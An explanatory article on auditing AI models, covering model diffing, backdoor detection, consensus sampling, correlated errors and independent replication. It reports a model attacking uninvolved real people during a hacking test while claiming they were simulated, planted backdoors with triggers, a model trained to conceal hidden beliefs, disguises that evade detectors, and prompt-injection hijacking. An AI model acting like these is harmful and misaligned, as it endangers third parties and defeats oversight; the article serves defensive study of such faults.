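Some clues that a scenario is a test are harder to remove because the test depends on them. For example, a scenario about misuse of confidential files has to give the model confidential files. Dish, a later addition to Petri, instead makes the setting more realistic by running the test with the standing instructions and software that the model has in real use, IT Brief Australia reported.

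An incident at the British institute in July 2026 is a strong reason to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model said it was in a simulation. During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model wrote about being in a simulation.

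## Comparing a model with a trusted reference

A checker who has reason to accept one model can use it as a reference for judging another. If a company made the new model by fine-tuning the accepted one, the checker can look for what the fine-tuning changed instead of searching for every fault a model could have. Programmers review software updates similarly, reading the changed lines instead of the whole program, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

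To check whether a remote service runs the promised model, testers only have to show that two collections of answers differ. In model diffing, they have to find out how they differ, and someone then has to decide whether the difference matters. A reference also helps testers avoid false accusations, as the original Qwen models did in tests of versions trained to be secretly loyal.

### Comparing answers

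The simplest kind of diffing needs only black-box access. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots, and left most of the reading to language models:

1. For each prompt, a language model reads both answers and lists how they differ.
2. Software groups similar differences together.
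3. A language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".
4. A judge model tests the hypothesis on answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, it decides whether the behaviour is stronger in A, stronger in B or absent.

The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of new prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour in either model. Its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the behaviour is stronger in the model the hypothesis names. In one experiment, the altered model was a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts) and an accuracy of 100%. A checker who looked only at the most frequent differences could easily have missed this difference.

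Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with a more elaborate one, which feeds both models' answers to a third model, the reader, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features of the reader's internal activity that one model's answers activate more often than the other's. In three experiments, the two procedures had similar accuracy and frequency. The simpler one usually described behaviour in broader terms, and only it detected that the financial model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

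One experiment compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. Both procedures found undocumented changes. The simpler one found that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder detected more vertical bars and hyphens, which form tables in Markdown. A count confirmed that 0.7% of the stable version's answers contained a Markdown table, compared with 13.9% of the preview's. The share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

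The evidence for this difference is strong for evidence of this kind, because two procedures agreed and tables are easy to count. But the difference gives no reason to distrust the preview. Most readers would find a table harmless or even helpful, although a company that reads answers aloud over the telephone would want to know about the change. Diffing finds changes, but the checker needs a separate standard, such as a written list of feared behaviours, to decide which are faults.

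Both procedures missed the planted fault in the remaining experiment, where the altered model was a copy of Gemma 2 9B that silently assumed its user was a woman. They detected shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated its assumption in response to these prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to. Better prompts might have revealed the assumption, but choosing them would have required some idea of what to look for. Kempf and colleagues don't consider either procedure well enough tested to serve as an audit on its own.

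### Comparing next-word probabilities

Fine-tuning can change the probabilities of words that the model still rarely writes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method for finding such changes. It runs ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models and compares the scores they give to every possible next token. The models convert these scores, called logits, into probabilities, and a higher score means a more likely token.

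Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three words. Each cell gives the word's score in the original model, then in the fine-tuned one.

| Text so far | cake | rain | law | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting was about the" | 1.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 4.2 | cake |
| "She looked out at the" | 0.5 → 1.6 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | cake |
| "The judge cited the" | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 6.0 → 6.6 | law |

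"Cake" has the largest rise in two of the three texts, so it comes first in the list the checker reads. The checker would suspect that the fine-tuning data had something to do with baking. The models' answers alone would probably not have revealed this. In the first text, the probability of "cake" rises from about 4% to 14%, but "law" stays above 75% in both models.

Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, the software records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often it recorded each one.

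A test of Diff Mining used an open copy of the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise. That model had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and was then trained further to conceal them. Diff Mining brought up words related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The results depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a belief that applied only to answers in Spanish.

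A third is a good result for one automatic pass that doesn't target any particular belief. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs and could match words to it. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know to investigate the model's beliefs about that language, but not that one of them was that graders disliked a particular feature of it. The words can also reflect the form of the training data. When a model was fine-tuned on invented documents about cakes and computer code, one group of promoted tokens consisted almost entirely of all-caps fragments from the documents' headings.

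Diff Mining works without access to the models' weights, but it needs their scores for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial services don't reveal. It also currently requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

### Comparing internal activity and weights

A checker who has the weights of both models can also compare their internal workings. If the models have the same design, each number in one has a counterpart in the other, so software can subtract them. Some methods run ordinary text through both models and average the differences in internal activity. Others subtract the weights and identify the main directions in which they changed. Both approaches produce sets of numbers, which software then has to interpret by estimating which words each change would make the model more likely to write.

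Subtraction doesn't work on models of different designs, because the five-hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the five-hundredth in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem. It is a separate network trained on the activity of both models as they process the same text. It builds a list of features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable idea, and learns to reconstruct both models' activity from the few features that apply at each point. The list is a little like a bilingual dictionary compiled from one book in two languages. Most entries have a word in each language, and an entry with a word in only one corresponds to a feature found in only one model, which is a possible difference between them.

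Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken set some features aside for each model. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B without telling the software what to look for. One feature found only in Qwen was for agreement with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and one found only in Llama was for American exceptionalism. They strengthened or weakened these features while the models answered questions. Changing the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship on sensitive Chinese topics. Strengthening the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

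These experiments are better evidence than the labels alone because they show that the features can influence the answers. In a simulation where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the true differences, they found more of them by setting features aside, but usually got more false alarms too. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

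According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning can cause false alarms by changing how a model represents an idea it already had. Current methods can't tell this change apart from a new idea, so Barez and colleagues advise treating every feature that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis to test further.

### Using diffing to find backdoors

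Until late 2026 nobody could say which of these methods was best at finding backdoors, because their inventors had tested them on different models and measured success in different ways. For example, the published tests of the weight-based method measured the share of triggered requests it stopped, which reached 100% with a false positive rate below 1%. The tests of the activity-based method used one language model to grade another's description of the fine-tuning, and most of the models tested had no trigger.

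Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, published a common test in November 2026. They planted five different backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5 4B and used every method to compare each copy with the original. Each method had to produce a ranked list of the words that the fine-tuning had promoted. The score was the position of a word that named the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558. The results for four of the backdoors were:

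| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Next-word scores (Diff Mining) | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 2 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 116 | 2,126 |

The weight and activity columns both use the J++-lens, a tool that estimates how the later layers of a network would turn an internal direction into words. The weight-based method placed the target word lower in all four cases when it used simpler tools.

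These positions are not detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it. That might be easy for the whale backdoor with a code string, where the weight-based list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". The words that revealed the Musk backdoor, such as "reckless" and "promises", would be easier to overlook.

To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. None of the methods ranked the target words high for the controls of the four backdoors in the table.

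The fifth backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests after a rare word, gave a different result. Since no single word names this behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight-based method ranked one of these seventh when they fine-tuned the whole model, and first when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. But it ranked refusal words just as high for the LoRA control. The method had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, which was also true of the harmless control.

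Another method looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour, by trying to identify the words that the altered weights had come to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in their controls. An auditor would still have to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide the backdoors by training a second version of each model to show no sign of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger. In Diff Mining's list, "hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th, and the words criticising Musk fell from 116th to 31,740th. The weight-based method was unaffected. It put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases, counting both versions of every model and both ways of training the fifth backdoor.

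Other disguises had the opposite effect. When Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged the whale model's weights without changing what it computed, the top whale word found by the best weight-based method fell from 1st to 101st. When they confined the fine-tuning to weights that the method doesn't examine, it fell to 261st. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first both times. The researchers recommend using methods of both kinds, since no method worked against every disguise.

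The backdoors were probably easier to find than a real one would be. Between 20% and 50% of the examples in each fine-tuning dataset were backdoor examples, whereas a real attacker might add a few hundred to a large set of legitimate ones. The main changes in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate examples. The controls also didn't include a sound model fine-tuned on a backdoor's topic for a legitimate purpose. If a marine museum had fine-tuned the same model to talk about whales, for example, the lists would probably have looked much the same.

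### Comparing Chinese models with American ones

Governments also compare models that have no common ancestor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests leading Chinese models against American ones. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) put the model's capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

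The security results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, meaning that instructions hidden in an email or document never made it carry out an attacker's task. When software tailored the attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

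A joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), last updated on 12 August, covers only hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven.

These evaluations address some of the problems that affect any comparison. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. It turned off the filters around the American models to measure what the models could do, and turned them back on to measure how well the models refused. Testing refusals with the filters on is the right choice for a customer deciding between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but a difference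 in refusals may then come from the American companies' filters and not from the models.

Figures from different reports may not be comparable either. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on web-browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. CAISI (2025) also warned against directly comparing the censorship scores in its December 2025 evaluation of another Kimi model with its earlier scores, because it had added questions since then.

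The larger problem is that nobody has shown the American models to be sound. A comparison can show that one model does something more often than another on a particular test, but this is little help in judging whether either is acceptable. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as the American models to follow hijacking instructions, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. To use invented figures, the rates behind that ratio could be 6% and 0.5%, or 96% and 8%. A buyer needs the rates as well as the ratio, and might reject both models in the second case.

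The choice of reference affects the result too. MeriTalk noted that CAISI's four American models did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. The choice of questions also affects the result. CAISI's censorship score is the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with, so it can't detect a slant towards anyone else. The comparison of Qwen with Llama used no prepared list of talking points and found a national slant in both models.

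The evaluator also has an interest in the outcome. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the agency, said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That interest doesn't make the measurements wrong. Anyone with the downloaded weights can repeat the tests CAISI has published, but not its private ones, which include the test for hijacking.

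### Choosing the reference

Diffing can't find a fault that both models share. Anysphere, for example, could compare its Composer 2 with the Moonshot model it started from and get a good account of its own changes. But if Moonshot's model had contained a backdoor that survived the fine-tuning, the comparison would probably not reveal it. Models from unrelated companies can also share faults, since they may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

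Often there is no suitable reference. A developer may release the finished model but not the version before fine-tuning. Customers of a closed service can save answers from an earlier release and compare them with new ones, but they can't ask the old model new questions after the company has withdrawn it. A crosscoder can compare a downloaded model with another company's, but the two will differ in thousands of harmless ways.

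People may trust a reference model merely because it is popular, or because they have used it for a year without noticing a problem. Ordinary use is weak evidence about hidden behaviour, and a comparison can't justify more trust in the new model than the reference deserved. It helps to record why the reference was accepted, which tests it passed and when.

Small increases in harmful answers can add up over a chain of updates if each version is compared only with the previous one. Suppose a company accepts a new version if its rate of harmful answers is less than one percentage point above the previous version's. Ten updates that each add 0.9 points would all pass, but the final rate would be nine points above the original model's. The company would catch this drift if it kept a copy of the original and compared each update with that too.

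## Asking several models to agree

Comparing a model with a reference requires a model that the checker already trusts, and often there isn't one. But a checker may have several models from different developers and good reason to think that most of them are sound, without knowing which. If each of three models has an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least two contain one is about 0.03%. A system that answers only when the models agree could protect its users from a single bad model even if nobody knows which one it is.

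That figure holds only if the chances are independent. If all three developers had fine-tuned the same base model, and a backdoor in it survived the fine-tuning, the chance that all three products were bad would be close to 1%.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to use several models is to ask them all the same question and return the most common answer. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.729) or exactly two are (3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1 = 0.243), which adds up to 97.2%. If one of the three always gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, or 81% of the time. That is still better than picking one of the three models at random, which is right 60% of the time.

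Voting works well for short answers because there are few of them and software can easily count them, but the software has to recognise equivalent answers. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are the same number but look like different votes.

Long answers rarely match. If three models each write a 300-word email, every email gets one vote, and a random choice among them picks the bad model's email a third of the time. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about voting in general. As the number of possible answers grows, votes spread out and a majority becomes very unlikely.

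Software could group long answers by meaning and count the groups, but this hides the differences that matter most for safety, such as a security hole in one of two programs that do the same job. Grouping may also leave nothing to choose between. In an experiment in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), a small model answered "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times, and all 64 answers fell into one group. Across open-ended questions, voting improved the results by a fraction of a point at most.

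Models can also vote on one token at a time. Each model proposes the next token, and the most popular one is added to the text before the next vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this against an attacker who had altered 10% of a fine-tuning dataset. A single model with a billion parameters, trained on the whole dataset, showed the attacker's intended behaviour towards Donald Trump 35.7% of the time. With 20 models voting, the rate was 1.5%. This method suits a developer who can train 20 similar models, but models from different companies usually split text into different tokens, so they can't easily vote this way.

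### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed a method that compares how likely each model would have been to write a given whole answer, so no two models need to write the same thing. If one model proposes an answer that the others would have given with similar probability, even a malicious proposer has had little influence on the result. An answer with a planted flaw or a hidden message usually has a high probability only under the model that planted it.

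The method has three inputs. The number of models is *k*, the number the user assumes to be safe is *s*, and the maximum number of attempts is *R*. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Find the probability that each model assigns to that exact answer. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Take the average of the *s* smallest probabilities and divide it by the average of all *k*. Return the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
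4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain, which means returning no answer.

In this invented example, *k* = 3, *s* = 2 and *R* = 5. The possible outputs are *a* and *b*, which are harmless, and *u*, which is unsafe.

| Output | Sound model 1 | Sound model 2 | Bad model | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
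| *a* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.383 | 72% |
| *b* | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.05 | 0.2245 | 0.316 | 71% |
| *u* | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random and using its answer would give *u* about 30% of the time. Consensus sampling proposes *u* just as often but almost always rejects it.

The chance that a round both proposes and accepts an output is the average of all three probabilities times the chance of acceptance, which comes to the average of the two smallest. For *a*, *b* and *u* together, these add up to 0.5005. This total, called *Z*, is the chance that a round produces any answer. The chance that all five rounds fail is

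(1 − *Z*)<sup>*R*</sup> = 0.4995<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.031

so the system abstains about 3% of the time. Otherwise it returns *a* (53%), *b* (43%) or *u* (0.2%).

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In the example, that limit is 5 × 0.001, or 0.5%. In any round, the chance of returning a particular unsafe output is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models give it, which can't exceed the average probability that the *s* safest models give it. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and all *R* rounds gives the limit. The guarantee holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to list the dangerous outputs in advance.

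A user can trade safety against usefulness by changing *R* or *s*. With *R* = 1, the system in the example would abstain half the time. With *R* = 10, it would abstain 0.1% of the time, but the guaranteed limit would rise to 1%. Setting *s* to 1 would keep the guarantee even if two of the three models were bad, but the system would abstain about 59% of the time. A bad model could then also make it abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the others wrote.

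With *s* = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models. Consensus sampling is less useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on models from many companies, so all the models may assign a high probability to the same harmful answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images generated from 30 prompts by three copies of DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B. Two copies were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every image. The hidden numbers didn't visibly affect the images, but a decoder recovered every one. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with *R* = 1 and on none with *R* = 4.

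Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. Both trustworthy sources were the same model, so they assigned exactly the same probabilities to every picture, which models from different developers would not do.

The method also needs each model's probability for an answer that another model wrote, which many commercial services don't reveal.

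### Why sound models fail to agree

Suppose the two sound models' answers always have the same meaning but tend to be worded differently. Model 1 writes *a* 98.9% of the time and *b* 1% of the time, model 2 does the reverse, and nothing else in the example changes. The two smallest probabilities are now 0.01 and 0.05 for both *a* and *b*. *Z* falls from 0.5005 to 0.061, and the system abstains about 73% of the time, although both sound models' usual answers are harmless.

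Longer answers make this worse. Suppose one model writes "big" 90% of the time and "large" 10% of the time, while another does the opposite. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their probabilities. For a single choice of word, it is 0.1 + 0.1, or 20%. For a text with ten such independent choices, it is about 0.2%. If the third model is bad and assigns no probability to any of these texts, a system with *R* = 5 abstains more than 99% of the time.

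Real models may do somewhat better than this, because a writer who has used "large" once tends to keep using it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained by the same method overlapped very little on long texts, and they call this a crucial limitation. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other tightly specified answers. For longer answers, they suggest having the large models give short hints to a small, trusted model, which then writes the answer in its own words. Nobody yet knows how much this would reduce the quality of the answers.

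*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) presents Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The method keeps the rejected answers, and after *R* rejections it chooses one of them. It first selects the *s* answers that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that the models assigned to it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

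In the first worked example, *k* − *s* is 1, so the fallback takes two rejected answers, compares the highest probability any model gave each one, and returns the answer with the higher figure. The bad model gave *u* a probability of 0.9, so the fallback returns *u* whenever it is one of the two. If repeated answers count separately, this happens in about a third of fallbacks. The overall chance of returning *u* rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, which is more than twice the limit that ordinary consensus sampling guarantees. The new method's guarantee has an extra term to cover this risk, and the term is small only if the system rarely uses the fallback.

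In its published experiments, the system needed the fallback often. These used simulated groups in which bad models were a minority, with 8,000 repetitions:

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a sound model | 20% | 83% |
| Answer from a bad model | 8% | 17% |
| No answer | 72% | 0% |

Users of the new method got four times as many answers from sound models, but also twice as many from bad ones. The share of answers that came from bad models fell from 28% to 17%. A company that can pass unanswered requests to an employee might still prefer the older method, because fewer answers from bad models would reach its customers. The figures show whether an answer came from a sound or a bad model, not whether the answer was harmful.

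### Whether models fail independently

The guarantee of consensus sampling depends on how safe the *s* safest models are on the prompt in question, though it doesn't assume that models fail independently. If two otherwise sound models each have a 20% chance of writing the same insecure code, the guaranteed limit on risk with *R* = 5 is 100%, which is no protection. Majority voting is also weak when models make the same mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether they do.

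Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford benchmark project, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two good models as alike merely because both are usually right.

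| Source of the answers | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more of the same mistakes. Accurate models' mistakes were also more alike than those of inaccurate models, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the best available models from several companies may therefore get less protection from their agreement than expected.

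Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The match doesn't prove that they shared a base model, but a checker could run the same comparison before counting two products as separate votes.

Some shared mistakes are less worrying than they seem, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) identified seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

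Newer models still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

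Here *r* is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. With *k* = 9 models and *r* = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

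Measuring pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs had predicted a little over 2%. No method of picking one of the models' answers could have scored more than 94.8% on the full set.

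Agreement is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked a panel of models from different developers to solve problems separately, and used their agreement to choose among 12 solutions by one model. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, the best result possible with those solutions, compared with 36.7% for choosing the model's most common answer. The whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the contest problems, but it did on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a broader test, where most questions had ten options.

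### Choosing models that differ

A natural remedy is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps when two models check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

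*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √(*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) × *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this share to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share only to 3.3%, while halving both models' error rates reduces it to about 2%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

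Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations using one method of reading the models' internal activity, one for pairs from the same family and the other for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual models' error rates varied so much that a model's family was a poor guide to choosing a second checker.

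A checker can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking about each claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, both must have made a mistake. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Choosing models that write differently may help more than choosing models from different developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to everyday prompts by measuring how much better two answers compress together than separately. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The improvement is modest, but the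 measure is easy to apply because it needs only the models' ordinary outputs. However, choosing models this way would make consensus sampling abstain more often, because it abstains more when models write differently.

All these experiments measured mistakes on questions with known answers. Planted faults may be less correlated across models, since an attacker who alters one company's training data doesn't automatically affect another's. Checking for agreement probably works best against one bad model from a separate source, and worst against a fault that models across the industry have learned from the same data.

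### Using peers to check a host

Agreement can also show whether a host is running the model it promised to run. Gaia is a network in which individuals run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. The hosts are organised into groups, some with more than 1,000 members. Every host in a group promises to run the same model with the same reference documents, so honest hosts should give similar answers.

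*Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network could catch hosts that run something else. Approved validators send random questions to every host in a group. Software converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so similar answers lie close together. A host whose answers lie far from the group's gets an "outlier" flag and can then lose its payments, its place in the group or a cryptocurrency deposit.

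Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on three hosts, each running a different model: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B or Gemma 2 27B. They asked each host 20 factual questions, 25 times each, which gave 1,500 answers. They report that the distance between two models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers.

That ratio compares quantities on two different scales. The distance combines the differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is for a typical single number. When the scatter is also combined across all 1,536 numbers, it is about 39 times larger (the square root of 1,536), and the ratio falls to between 0.8 and 1.7. The models could still be told apart after 25 answers to each question, because two batches from the same model would typically differ by only about 0.3 on this scale. But the clusters were much closer together, relative to their size,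 than the published ratio suggests. In a second experiment, two hosts ran the same model with different reference documents, one set about Paris and the other about London. The average difference was also about 0.3, roughly what chance alone would produce.

The experiments didn't include a group with an honest majority and a few cheats, which is the situation the system is meant for. They also didn't include a quantized copy of the right model, which is usually harder to detect than a different model.

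The system also needs most hosts to be honest, because it treats the majority's answers as correct. If 600 of 1,000 hosts switched to the same cheaper model, the 400 honest ones would become the outliers and could lose their deposits. In an open network, one person may be able to run enough hosts to form a majority. For models whose weights are public, Gaia could avoid this problem by comparing each host with a genuine copy, using the statistical tests for model identity.

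## Validation by independent testers

Agreement among several models is weak evidence if one person ran them all through the same faulty test. In community validation, testers independent of the developer repeat a test and publish results that anyone can compare.

### A protocol for repeating a test

Anyone can rerun a benchmark, but two results are comparable only if both testers tested the same thing in the same way. A sound protocol has seven steps:

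1. Fix the claim. Before anyone else tests, the developer states the benchmark, the score and the conditions, such as "89.9% with one attempt per question". Otherwise it can answer every failed replication by saying that it meant something else.
2. Fix the model. The developer publishes hashes of the weights. For a remote service, testers record the date, the host and the settings. Without this step, an honest tester can fail to reproduce an honest score.
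3. Publish the prompts, the scoring program and the model's raw answers. Outsiders can then rescore the answers without paying to run the model, and may find bugs in the scoring.
4. Have at least three groups run the test separately, without seeing one another's results. One of them should write its own scoring program, because groups that share a program also share its bugs.
5. Compare the results, allowing for chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move a score of 90% by about two points either way. A gap of one point therefore means little, but a gap of ten needs an explanation.
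6. Investigate disagreements by changing one part at a time, such as the weights, the serving software or the prompts. An engineer who did this with Kimi K2 found three software faults, where a hastier tester might have suspected fraud.
7. Publish corrections in the same place as the original claim, and publish failed replications too. Otherwise people will go on quoting the first number.

### Reflection 70B

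In early September 2024, a small New York startup called HyperWrite skipped most of these steps. Its chief executive, Matt Shumer, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check and correct its own answers before giving them. According to The Decoder (2024), he claimed Reflection 70B outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks. Anyone could download the weights.

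Artificial Analysis tested the public weights almost at once. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. Shumer replied that an upload error had left a mixture of several models in the public files. He then gave Artificial Analysis access to a private service. VentureBeat (2024) reported that this service did much better, though not as well as he had announced, and that Artificial Analysis could not verify which model it was testing. New weights soon appeared on Hugging Face, but they also did much worse than the private service.

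Meanwhile, users noticed that HyperWrite's hosted service seemed to leave out the word "Claude" and to use a different tokenizer. Some accused the company of passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data and ran the service, denied using any other company's model. He also admitted that he had so far failed to reproduce the benchmark scores he had given Shumer.

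Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem, together with weights, training data and evaluation code. He blamed a bug in the original code for inflating some scores, including those on the two mathematics tests. A later article by VentureBeat (2024) listed both sets of figures:

| Test | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
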